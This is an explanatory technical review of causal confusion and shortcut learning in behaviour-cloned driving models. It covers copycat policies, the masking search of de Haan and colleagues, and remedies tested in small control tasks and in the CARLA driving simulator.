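# Do remedies for causal confusion and shortcut learning improve driving models on realistic benchmarks?

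## What is causal confusion in a driving model, and what would it mean for a remedy to transfer?

Many self-driving models learn by imitation. In behaviour cloning, engineers record an expert driver, either a person or a program with full knowledge of a simulated town, and train a neural network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from ALVINN, an early network that mapped road images to steering commands, to PilotNet, a later one that controlled a real car after training on human demonstrations.

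A network trained this way can predict the expert's decisions very well and still drive badly. One reason is causal confusion, in which the network relies on something that accompanies or follows from those decisions but doesn't cause them. Researchers have had remedies since about 2019, but they first tested them in small control tasks and video games with a deliberately added misleading cue. Whether the remedies also improve driving models on realistic benchmarks is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on what "improve" means.

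### Training on the expert's road, driving on one's own

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, give a typical formulation. Each training example *i* holds an observation oᵢ (one camera image and the car's own speed), a navigation command cᵢ such as "take the next right", and the expert's action aᵢ. Training looks for the parameters θ of a policy π that minimise

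Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ),

where ℓ measures the gap between the predicted action and the expert's. The command is there because the same junction calls for different actions depending on where the car is going. Nothing in the sum refers to collisions, or to anything that happens after the action.

That omission matters because a policy's actions determine its later inputs. A car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb has a view of the road that is missing from the expert's data, because the expert never drifted. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy brings about is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if a policy errs with probability ε per step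 in the expert's situations, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps of its own driving. A classifier with independent inputs would make Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1. Their remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which the learner drives, the expert labels the situations the learner got into, and the next policy trains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors.

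Testing has the same divide. Open-loop evaluation compares a model's predictions with a recording, which the predictions cannot change. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives, and its actions affect the inputs it receives next. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) describes several benchmarks that fall in between. In NAVSIM, the model makes a single plan from a recorded scene and cannot revise it. NAVSIM simulates the plan for four seconds while other road users repeat their recorded movements, then scores it. HUGSIM reconstructs recorded scenes in enough detail to render camera views even when the car leaves the recorded path, but it scores the predicted trajectory rather than the path driven. The CARLA simulator is fully closed-loop, and Bench2Drive runs 220 routes in it.

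### Shortcuts and the brake light on the dashboard

A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on data similar to the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures made the same way, but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear in any corner, because it had learned location instead of shape. A network that had overfitted would have got the training pictures right but failed even on new pictures made the same way. Held-out data of this kind can therefore expose overfitting but not a shortcut, since the cue is as reliable there as in training. Geirhos and colleagues warn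 that simply collecting far more data does not make such cues disappear.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the form this takes when a machine imitates an expert. Their illustration, a thought experiment, has two identical networks. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard. Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. On the dashboard is a lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but on the road only B drives well. Network A has learned to brake when the lamp is on, and the lamp comes on only when the car is already braking, so a pedestrian in the road makes no difference to it.

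The lamp predicts braking because an expert who brakes for a pedestrian keeps the pedal down for many frames, and the lamp is already lit in all but the first. De Haan and colleagues show formally that the previous state and action influence every part of the current observation, so parts that have no bearing on the expert's decision still correlate with it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates the example with the road hazard as the hidden common cause of both the braking and the lit lamp.

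An intervention can show whether the lamp causes the expert to brake. If someone switches the lamp on by hand and leaves the road as it is, the expert's braking does not change, so the lamp is not a cause. In the notation of causal inference, a robust policy has to model p(A | do(X)), the expert's action when someone has *set* the observation to X. Behaviour cloning instead learns p(A | X), the action that accompanies X in the recordings. The same intervention can test a trained model. If the model's plan changes when only the lamp changes, the model relies on the lamp, and that reliance is causal confusion where the expert would not have reacted.

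### One hundred frames at a traffic light

Causal confusion can happen without a lamp. A model that receives several past frames can often infer the expert's last action from them, and repeating that action is usually a good guess at the next one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the model can easily infer past actions from its inputs. Their example is a car waiting at a red light.

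In a hypothetical 100-frame recording, the expert brakes in frames 1 to 60, the light turns green, and the expert presses the throttle in frames 61 to 100. A policy that always repeats the expert's previous action would be right in 98 of the 99 frames that have a predecessor, or 99.0 per cent, missing only frame 61. A policy that responded to the light but misread it in three of those 99 frames would score lower, at 97.0 per cent.

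When the two policies drive in closed loop, each receives its own previous action as input. The policy that responds to the light pulls away, perhaps a frame or two late. The copying policy starts at rest with the brake on, so it copies its last action and keeps braking. It is wrong in all 40 frames from the 61st on and would stay wrong for as long as it ran. In the open-loop test, the same mistake lasted one frame, because by frame 62 the previous action in the input was the expert's throttle and copying was correct again.

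Overfitting does not explain this, because any other recording of a traffic light contains just as few switches. Wen and colleagues point out that when a policy receives a longer history, it assigns a higher likelihood to held-out expert actions but earns less reward in the environment. They also tested for copying in six simulated robot-control tasks by measuring how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. In the one-legged Hopper task, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the cloned policy, so the clone's actions were much easier to predict from its earlier ones than the expert's were. Some of the cloned "half-cheetah" robots never started moving. A policy that receives only the current frame cannot copy in this way, but a single frame does not show how fast the other cars are going.

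### A result from a driving game

An early, incidental sign of the problem in driving appears in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). The paper tested whether an overhead picture of nearby cars and pedestrians helps a policy trained on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In one variant, the picture also showed the car's own recent path. De Haan and colleagues reprinted the comparison with and without this path for the view that turns with the car. The original paper also includes the comparison for a view with north always at the top.

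| Overhead view | Own history shown | Held-out perplexity | Average distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | no | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |
| Direction of travel | yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| North-up | no | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 ± 2.18 |
| North-up | yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 ± 6.32 |

Perplexity here measures how poorly the policy predicts the expert on held-out data, so lower is better. (Wang and colleagues describe it as a negative log-likelihood, which is presumably why it can fall below 1.) With the history, perplexity improved from 0.989 to 0.834, but the driving got much worse. The distance figure dropped by almost half, and collisions nearly doubled. That figure, which de Haan and colleagues label only "Distance", is the average distance between interventions. The game's own AI intervened whenever the car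 got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, and a copying policy would be expected to stand still. These results are consistent with the claim in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) that low validation loss is necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability.

The collision figures are uncertain, with spreads nearly as large as the figures themselves, though the pattern is the same in both views. Extra input can also harm driving for reasons other than causal confusion. Adding a road map to the direction-of-travel view cut the distance to 218.94, but held-out perplexity also worsened slightly, to 1.010. Only adding the history combined better prediction with worse driving. Wang and colleagues blamed a tendency of behaviour cloning to overfit to the expert's data distribution, but this cannot be overfitting in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues, because the held-out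 score improved. De Haan and colleagues took the result as strong evidence of causal confusion. It is strong evidence of the symptom, better prediction with worse driving, but nobody altered the history while the policy was driving to see whether its actions changed, so the policy's reliance on the history remains an inference.

### Is it anything more than compounding error?

A car can fail in closed loop even without a misleading cue. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle* that leading models which plan 86 to 95 per cent of turns successfully on NAVSIM pass only 9 to 68 per cent of them when they have to drive the turns themselves. They traced the problem to small heading errors. Plans from one model, garage, went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of junction frames when the car was placed where the human had been, and in 12 per cent when it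 had driven there itself. Turning the car by four degrees at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Correcting each plan by the car's current heading error fixed about half of the failed turns, while the same correction with a random sign fixed almost none.

This is ordinary compounding error, in which the model does well from the expert's positions and badly from its own. The copying policy at the traffic light goes wrong earlier, at frame 61, when the car is still exactly where the expert had it. An average over 99 predictions hides this single mistake, which feedback then turns into forty.

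Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, think the causal language is a mistake. They argue that in the set-ups of de Haan and colleagues, the learner can observe everything relevant, including the previous action. P(a | do(s)) therefore equals P(a | s), and behaviour cloning would recover the expert given unlimited data covering every situation. In practice, they argue, some error is unavoidable because data are finite or the model cannot represent the expert exactly. This error is especially harmful because the learner relies on features that predict actions well in the recordings but shift sharply once its own actions affect them. They grant that an unobserved common cause would do damage even with infinite data.

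The traffic light fits their account rather well. "Brake was on, light is now green" occurs once in 99 predictions in the recording, and a learner with enough such moments and enough capacity would get them right. But the two camps disagree more about the diagnosis and the cure than about the symptoms. Both expect a policy that depends heavily on its previous action, predicts the expert well and drives badly. From here on, "causal confusion" refers to that dependence, which can be measured whichever diagnosis is right. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly treat copying and related problems as one family, and as a persistent hazard under either name. They add that each instance has so far needed either its own fix or burdensome expert queries, as in DAgger, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another.

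### Why the car's own speed is hard to classify

Masking the brake lamp does a driving model no harm, but masking the speedometer removes information it needs. Codevilla and colleagues gave their model the car's speed because without it a network cannot learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. Speed, unlike the lamp, also passes the intervention test for a real cause of the expert's action. If the speed changes and the road stays the same, a competent driver acts differently. For example, a car closing on a stationary lorry at 60 km/h has to brake sooner than one at 20 km/h.

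The car's speed also reflects what the expert has just been doing. In Codevilla and colleagues' data, a stopped car nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so a network can learn that zero speed means no throttle. They called this the inertia problem and found that it made cars in CARLA stop excessively and have difficulty starting again.

Information about the car's own motion plays the same double role in current models. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. A linear decoder could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal representation of the camera images whether an obstacle stood in the lane, yet the planned path ran into the obstacle in 58.1 per cent of samples. On a set of unusual road scenes, removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the forward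 part of the plan about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. The failure persisted in closed loop, where the car could still have stopped comfortably. *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that a correct speed hint improved every vision-language model's judgement of the car's current speed, while a false hint, which the models used without checking it against the images, pushed performance below a random baseline.

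Speed is therefore a shortcut only to a degree, and only in situations where the scene should change the plan but the model follows the speed reading instead. A remedy should not aim to eliminate reliance on speed. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reaches a similar position by examining evaluation. It finds that ego status dominates open-loop results, but argues that a safety-critical system should not decide on ego status alone. Nobody has specified how much reliance is right.

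### Three claims inside the word "transfer"

These difficulties mostly go away in a confounded environment, because the researchers plant the cue and so know what the policy should ignore. De Haan and colleagues built each of their tasks twice, once with the previous action added to the observation (the confounded version) and once without it (the clean version). In the Atari game Pong, as in the driving game, the policy trained with the added cue had a lower held-out loss but earned a lower reward. A remedy succeeds if it raises the reward on the confounded version towards that on the clean version, which shows how much there is to gain.

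Road data come in no clean version. De Haan and colleagues said as much, noting that real problems often have no privileged "original" observation to go back to, and they acknowledged that they had validated their own cure, a search over which inputs the policy should use, only in "somewhat simpler synthetic settings". To say that such a remedy transfers to realistic driving is to make up to three claims:

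1. Reliance on the shortcut falls in the realistic model.
2. The model's closed-loop score rises.
3. The score rises because reliance fell.

Evidence about reliance comes from altering one input and holding the others fixed. *CausalVAD* (2026) does this for the planner VAD-tiny by disturbing the speed reading, and the planning error rises sharply when the reading is removed. For the reasons just given, such a test can show that a model depends on speed but not that it depends on speed too much. A remedy can also eliminate reliance on an input by deleting it from the model, but the model then loses whatever it legitimately needed that input for.

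The practical goal of a remedy is a higher closed-loop score. A gain is most informative in a same-backbone comparison, where the models share architecture, data and training budget and differ only in the remedy. Even then, the score does not show how the remedy worked. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) points out that a high benchmark score does not identify which information the model used. Gao and colleagues did not set out to remove any shortcut, yet they raised one model's pass rate on turns from 19 to 76 per cent with ordinary further training followed by DAgger in a simulator.

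The causal claim requires both of the other claims to hold, plus further evidence. If a remedy works by weakening a shortcut, its gains should be concentrated where the shortcut misleads, such as setting off after a stop or braking for an obstacle at a steady speed. A control given the same extra training, but without the part of the remedy meant to weaken the shortcut, should not show those gains. Such controls can change the conclusion. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their model further on data with perturbed navigation routes, the pass rates of two variants on turns in one benchmark rose by 8 and 9 percentage points over the models they started from. A control trained for just as long without new data showed most of the same gain.

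## How was causal confusion first cured in small control tasks and games?

The first remedy for causal confusion treated it as a problem of choosing inputs. A policy that receives only the parts of the observation that the expert's action depends on cannot rely on the others. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, ran it in the task with different subsets, and kept the subset that gave the highest reward. In five small tasks, this recovered much or all of the performance lost to a misleading cue.

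### Five tasks with the previous action on display

In MountainCar, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hopper is the one-legged robot that Wen and colleagues later tested for copying. The other three tasks are Atari games: Pong and two driving games, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, de Haan and colleagues trained an expert by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) and recorded what it did.

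They then built a confounded and a clean version of each task. In MountainCar and Hopper, the observation is a short list of numbers, and the confounded version adds the previous action to the list. The clean version has random noise in that slot, so both networks have the same number of inputs. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen for the confounded version and left the screen unchanged for the clean one. The learner is not told which number or patch of the screen holds the action.

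Policies trained on clean inputs and policies trained on confounded inputs both predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The clean-input policies' reward rose towards the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, but the confounded policies either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward or never reached it.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by de Haan and colleagues asked whether the lesson was simply to leave past actions out of the imitator's inputs. That would be enough in these tasks, because the designers added the cue themselves, but the method is meant for cases in which nobody knows where the cue is.

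### Why recordings do not reveal the cause

De Haan and colleagues describe the expert with a causal graph. An arrow from one variable to another means the first helps determine the second. The previous state and action, together called Z, have arrows to every component X₁, …, Xₙ of the current observation. Some components, the causes, have arrows to the expert's action A. The others are nuisance variables, which correlate with A only through Z.

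In the graph, do(X) deletes every arrow into X, including those from Z, so a component can be associated with A only through its own arrow to A. The components that remain independent of A under do(X) are therefore exactly those without an arrow to A. It follows that a learner that matches the expert's p(A | do(X)) for every X and A must have the same arrows as the expert. This proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are statistically independent only where the graph implies it.

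The usual way to look for causal links in recordings, without intervening, is to test whether a component still carries information about the action once Z is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar. On their own, the two real causes, position and velocity, carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the previous action, a nuisance variable, carried 0.654. Once Z was known, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, so the test would have found no cause of the expert's action.

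It fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The old position, velocity and action determine the new position and velocity, so the new values add no information to Z, which violates faithfulness. De Haan and colleagues expected the same failure wherever part of the state is determined by the past or never changes, such as the frame of the car in a camera image or a fixed destination. They concluded that the learner has to intervene.

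### One network for every subset of inputs

Each of the n components either is a cause or is not, which gives 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues write a graph as a mask G, a list of n ones and zeros. The policy is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where ⊙ multiplies each input by its entry in the mask, so that a zero blanks the input out. The network f also receives the mask itself and can thus distinguish a blanked input from one that happens to be zero. During training, every example comes with a fresh random mask, and the network learns to predict the expert's action as well as it can from whatever is left. One training run therefore produces 2ⁿ policies, most of them bad.

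The second stage searches among them, and it has two modes. In the first, policy execution, the learner acts:

1. Draw a mask, at first completely at random.
2. Run the policy with that mask for one episode and record the return, which is the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the mask, with one weight wᵢ for each input.
4. Draw the next mask with a preference for inputs with high weights, and repeat.

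At the end, the method keeps the mask that the regression rates highest. The regression makes the search feasible because 30 inputs give about 1.1 billion possible masks but only 30 weights to estimate. De Haan and colleagues assume that a mask's score, or "energy", is the linear sum w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ plus a constant, and that its probability grows exponentially with this score. Each input can then be drawn independently, with input i entering the next mask with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where σ is the logistic function and the temperature τ sets how strongly the search favours what has worked so far.

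The second mode uses an expert's answers instead of returns. The learner runs a mixture of its policies, finds the situations where the actions chosen under different masks differ most, and asks the expert what to do in them. It then scores each mask by how well its policy matches the answers. This requires fewer expert queries than DAgger because the answers are only used to choose among existing policies.

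### The search worked by hand

The code that de Haan and colleagues released for MountainCar has three inputs (position, velocity and previous action), and so eight masks. Each step subtracts one point and an episode lasts at most 200 steps, so the worst possible return is −200. The returns in this table are invented for illustration, assuming that the car never escapes the valley without velocity as an input, and that including the previous action lowers the return when velocity is available.

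| Position | Velocity | Previous action | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −140 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −120 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −200 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −200 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −180 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −160 |

Every mask appears once, so the ordinary regression weight of an input is its average return when present minus its average return when absent. The weights are −170 − (−180) = 10 for position, −150 − (−200) = 50 for velocity, and −185 − (−165) = −20 for the previous action. The method keeps the inputs with positive weights, position and velocity, and that mask has the best return in the table.

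The released code uses ridge regression, which here shrinks the weights by a third, to 6.7, 33.3 and −13.3. At the code's temperature of 10, the next mask would include position with probability 0.66, velocity with probability 0.97 and the previous action with probability 0.21. The search would then draw the best mask about half the time, up from one time in eight at the start. A real search doesn't try all the masks in order, and its returns are noisy. The code runs 20 episodes by default.

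The linear model predicts −135 for the best mask instead of −120, because it cannot express that the previous action matters only when velocity is present. Only the signs of its coefficients have to be right. But the four masks without velocity all return −200, so those trials contain no information about the other two inputs. This is harmless with three inputs but could be a serious problem with many.

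### What the search recovered

The Atari games provide only pixels as input, so there is no ready list of variables to mask. De Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each picture into a small set of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. A penalty during training encourages each number to describe a separate feature. They used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

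| Task | Inputs to mask | Search by trial runs | Search by expert queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3 | closed most of the gap to the clean version | closed part of the gap |
| Hopper | 14 | closed most of the gap | closed part of the gap |
| Pong | 30 | matched the clean version | ineffective |
| Enduro | 30 | improved, but fell short of the clean version | ineffective |
| UpNDown | 50 | matched the clean version | ineffective |

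For Atari, the clean version in this comparison uses the same compressed pictures, and the compression itself had already cost some reward.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by trial runs needed only tens of episodes, and de Haan and colleagues checked that it had kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until a second network cannot distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper and never rose above chance on the Atari games. On Hopper, however, GAIL's training curves did not differ significantly with and without the added cue. A reviewer suggested that this was because a policy that relies on the wrong cause ends up in different situations from the expert, which the second network can detect. Dropout, which also blanks inputs at random during training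 but involves no search afterwards, helped less on both control tasks.

To see what information the search had removed in Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the discarded numbers with random values and reconstructed the picture. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, but the printed digit changed or became unreadable. When they used a random mask of the same size instead, the ball and paddles changed too.

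The failure of expert queries on Atari matters more for driving than the successes do. According to De Haan and colleagues, the queries failed because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. Open-loop evaluation has the same weakness. A policy using a given mask can match the expert in nearly all the sampled situations and still lose the game because of the few where it differs.

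### Doubts about the test tasks and the cure

Spencer and colleagues object that the tasks are too easy. With 25 expert recordings, their plain behaviour cloning scored −107.8 on MountainCar, against −99.6 for the expert, and 3,258 on Hopper, against 3,554. Those are the standard tasks, and de Haan and colleagues also found that cloning does well on clean inputs, so the scores alone don't contradict their findings. But Spencer and colleagues also repeated experiments in which de Haan and colleagues and others had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different model classes. Consistent with this, more demonstrations sometimes closed the gap on confounded inputs too. The MountainCar code trains on only 300 examples by default, so part of the search's benefit may have come from compensating for a shortage of data.

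Newer test beds hide some relevant information from the learner, which addresses one objection to the earlier ones. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated four-legged robot crosses a windy maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. Policies that use the compass steer into walls when the wind changes direction, while policies that ignore it learn to get through. Like the earlier tests, this is a simulated control task with a cue planted by its designers.

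Without its search, the masked policy of de Haan and colleagues did worse than plain cloning in a larger retest on Atari. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) compares several methods on 27 games with the previous action printed on the screen. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and a human player is 100, the masked policy had a median score of 36.2 per cent, against 44.1 for plain cloning. It did worse in 22 of the 27 games, including all three that de Haan and colleagues had used. In Pong, it scored −2.7 against 3.2.

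This comparison alone would be unfair because it leaves out the search, the half of the method that de Haan and colleagues credit with most of its performance. But the paper also tested the method with trial runs, and the results improved only slightly. The paper suggests that the difficulty lies in compressing images into separate factors. Wen and colleagues blamed the same step when the method did poorly on their robot-control tasks.

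### Would the method work in a car that drives from cameras?

De Haan and colleagues left realistic scenarios to future work. Their method's requirements are clear enough to compare with the conditions a car faces. The first is that the inputs separate causes from nuisance variables.

They tested this requirement by rotating the three MountainCar inputs, so that each new input mixed position, velocity and previous action, with no information lost overall. After 30 trial runs, the reward was −145, compared with −137 for the original inputs, and after 20 expert queries it was −165, compared with −140. Mixing the inputs hurts because a mask can no longer remove the previous action while keeping the velocity. For example, suppose the policy receives velocity plus previous action as one number and velocity minus previous action as the other. Keeping either number keeps some of the previous action,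 and dropping both loses the velocity.

A camera image is entangled in this way, since no single pixel represents a pedestrian or a brake lamp. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a network cannot learn to separate such factors from unlabelled data unless its designers build in assumptions about the model and the data. Compression also loses detail. On eight confounded Atari games, *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports a median of 47.9 per cent for cloning from the fixed features of an image-reconstruction network, against 62.7 for cloning directly from the images. On a road, the lost detail could be a distant pedestrian, who takes up few pixels and hardly affects the reconstruction.

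In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that separation is unnecessary. They applied the same mask and search to ordinary image features in a simulated task where a two-armed robot passes a cube from one hand to the other. The training scenes contained six irrelevant cubes that were absent from the test scenes. In the test scenes, the standard policy completed 23 per cent of the transfers and theirs 82 per cent.

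Chen and colleagues prove that a policy can learn the expert's rule from the true causes even if the inputs influence one another, but not that a mask can remove a nuisance that shares an input with a cause. Their features keep the layout of the image, which probably helped, because an irrelevant cube in a fixed place mainly affects the features for that place. Since the cubes never moved during training, they could not reveal the expert's last action as a printed digit does, so the test may have measured sensitivity to an unfamiliar scene more than causal confusion. A random mask reached 48 per cent without a search. Chen and colleagues also concede that with 153,600 features (512 × 15 × 20), the search can try only a tiny fraction of the possible masks.

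Work on camera-driven planners has got as far as switching groups of learned factors on and off. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (2026) splits a planner's features into those that two image encoders share and those specific to each, then trains policies on different combinations. The shared features alone scored 83.0 on PDMS, NAVSIM's combined measure of safety, road compliance, progress and comfort, and all the features together scored 87.5. Every added group raised the score, so the experiment identified no nuisance features to remove, and the paper does not claim strict causal identification.

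The method also requires trial runs or an expert who will answer questions. The NeurIPS reviewers of de Haan and colleagues' paper raised both as problems for real-world use. Running a half-trained policy to measure its reward may be unsafe, and a person shown an isolated situation may find it hard to say what they would have done. A simulator such as CARLA removes the danger, and an expert program can answer queries at any moment, but the expert-query mode failed on images.

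Trial runs can provide too little information, as the MountainCar example showed. If a car needed ten of thirty factors at once, a random mask would include all ten only once in 1,024 draws on average. Nearly every early trial could end in much the same crash, leaving little data for the regression to learn from.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) presents a method that needs neither expert queries nor rewards. The method varies the state in which an episode starts to determine what to mask. It was tested on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and Reacher, a simulated arm. Starting a car in chosen situations is easy in a simulator but much harder on a road. Later work on camera-driven planners avoids trial runs by using backdoor adjustment, a statistical correction for a common cause.

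Even when trials are safe and the factors are perfectly separated, the policy must be able to work without the nuisance factor. If a misleading signal has its own input, removing that input can be enough. Guo and colleagues trained a small network to correct a larger robot model's actions by learning from a human operator. They prove that if the small network receives the larger model's action, its training problem becomes identical to imitating the operator from scratch, however much data there is. When they withheld that input, success rates in simulated tasks were 19 to 36 percentage points higher than those of the uncorrected models.

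The car's speed cannot be masked out this way, because the policy needs it. A search by trial runs would probably give speed a positive weight and keep it, which would be correct by the method's own standard but would leave the inertia problem unsolved. The same goes for past camera frames. A mask is on or off for the whole drive, but the policy needs to use the car's speed when approaching a red light without letting it hold the car back when the light turns green.

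## Did remedies for copying past actions survive the move from robot control to a driving simulator?

A training method can keep the car's speed or past camera frames as inputs, rather than masking them, and make copying past actions less successful. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers proposed four such methods and tested each on simulated robots and in the CARLA driving simulator, so the results show fairly directly what transferred. One method more than doubled a walking robot's reward but did not improve driving in dense simulated traffic. Two later methods did, although the driving model was weak and had no speed input.

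### Hiding the car's recent path

The earliest of the four comes from *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), which describes a driving network that researchers at the self-driving company Waymo trained on about 60 days of human driving. The network's input is a drawn overhead view of the road, the traffic lights and the surrounding vehicles. The view also shows the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots.

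In the recordings, the trail of the car's past positions shows an expert slowing down before a stop sign. A network can therefore learn to stop only when the trail shows the car already slowing, and then run the sign when it has to start braking itself. Bansal and colleagues deleted the past positions from a random half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position. In those examples, the network had to use the rest of the picture to learn when to stop.

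In simulation, the finished network behaved correctly in 20 scenarios both with and without the stop sign drawn, so the sign affected its plan. But the tests don't show what the dropout contributed, because all five versions that Bansal and colleagues compared had it. The plainest version, which used only cloning with dropout, also handled stop signs. However, it hit a parked car in about half of the trials where it should have steered around one, and it never recovered when it started out of position on the approach to a curve. Adding examples with disturbed trajectories and extra penalties for collisions and leaving the road largely fixed those failures.

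### More training data, more standing still

Codevilla and colleagues measured the inertia problem with a new benchmark, NoCrash. A car drives 25 routes through a CARLA town in each of several weather conditions, with no traffic, regular traffic or dense traffic. An attempt succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a significant collision. Running a red light does not end the attempt. All the training data come from one town, and the benchmark tests whether the driving generalises to a second town and two further weather conditions.

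A failure was attributed to inertia if the car had stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. These failures became more common as the training set grew. In the empty second town in new weather, where there were no other cars to wait for, a model trained on 10 hours of driving completed 90.67 per cent of its attempts and ran out of time in 4 per cent. A model trained on 100 hours completed 55.33 per cent and ran out of time in 42 per cent.

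A shortcut would produce this result, because longer recordings of the same expert mostly add more of the same waiting. But the effect was not uniform. In the second town in familiar weather, going from 10 to 100 hours of recordings reduced timeouts from 12.67 to 7.67 per cent and raised the success rate from 66.00 to 72.33 per cent.

Codevilla and colleagues' remedy was to add a second output that predicts the car's speed from the image. Predicting speed well requires image features that capture visual cues to speed, such as free space ahead, which should make the controls depend less on the speed reading. In the second town in new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 per cent without traffic and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, though some cars still stalled. Later researchers compared remedies on NoCrash using models that also had this output, so even their baselines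 included a partial remedy.

The random seed used in training can greatly affect results on this benchmark. Codevilla and colleagues show two models that differ only in their seed. One crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other stopped too much and ran out of time more often. If a remedy reduces stalls but increases crashes, its effect is therefore hard to distinguish from that of a different seed.

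### Why the adversary is told the current action

Later comparisons adapted Bansal and colleagues' dropout to other inputs by blanking past observations with probability 0.5. The policy is still trained by ordinary cloning, but it has to predict the expert's action aₜ from the current observation and whatever remains of the history. This is less selective than the original method. Deleting the trail of dots that marked the car's past positions still left ChauffeurNet with the past positions of other vehicles, whereas blanking a past camera frame hides their motion as well as the car's own.

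Wen and colleagues tried to remove only the harmful information. Their method trains three networks together. An encoder E compresses the observation history into a code eₜ, a decoder F predicts the expert's action aₜ from the code, and an adversary D predicts the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the same code. The encoder is trained to make the decoder's predictions accurate and the adversary's inaccurate.

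The adversary receives the current action aₜ as well as the code eₜ. If it received only the code, the encoder would have to remove all information about the previous action, aₜ₋₁. At a red light, the previous action and the correct current action are both "brake", so removing one would remove the other. Given aₜ, the adversary can already infer whatever aₜ reveals about aₜ₋₁, so the encoder gains nothing by removing that information. The encoder maximises H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ), the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the code and the current action are known.

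In the 100-frame recording of a traffic light, the adversary could predict the previous action from the current one in 98 of 99 frames. The exception is frame 61, where the action switches from brake to throttle and a policy that copies the previous action gets it wrong. A trace of the braking in the encoder's code would help the adversary at that frame, so the encoder has information to remove there.

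The full objective is

min over E and F, max over D, of L(F(eₜ), aₜ) + λ KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α L(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁),

averaged over the training data. L is a prediction error, and μₜ is the code before the encoder adds random noise to it. The middle term is an information bottleneck, which penalises the code for carrying any information at all, so that only what helps to predict the action is worth keeping. The constants λ and α set the strength of the two penalties.

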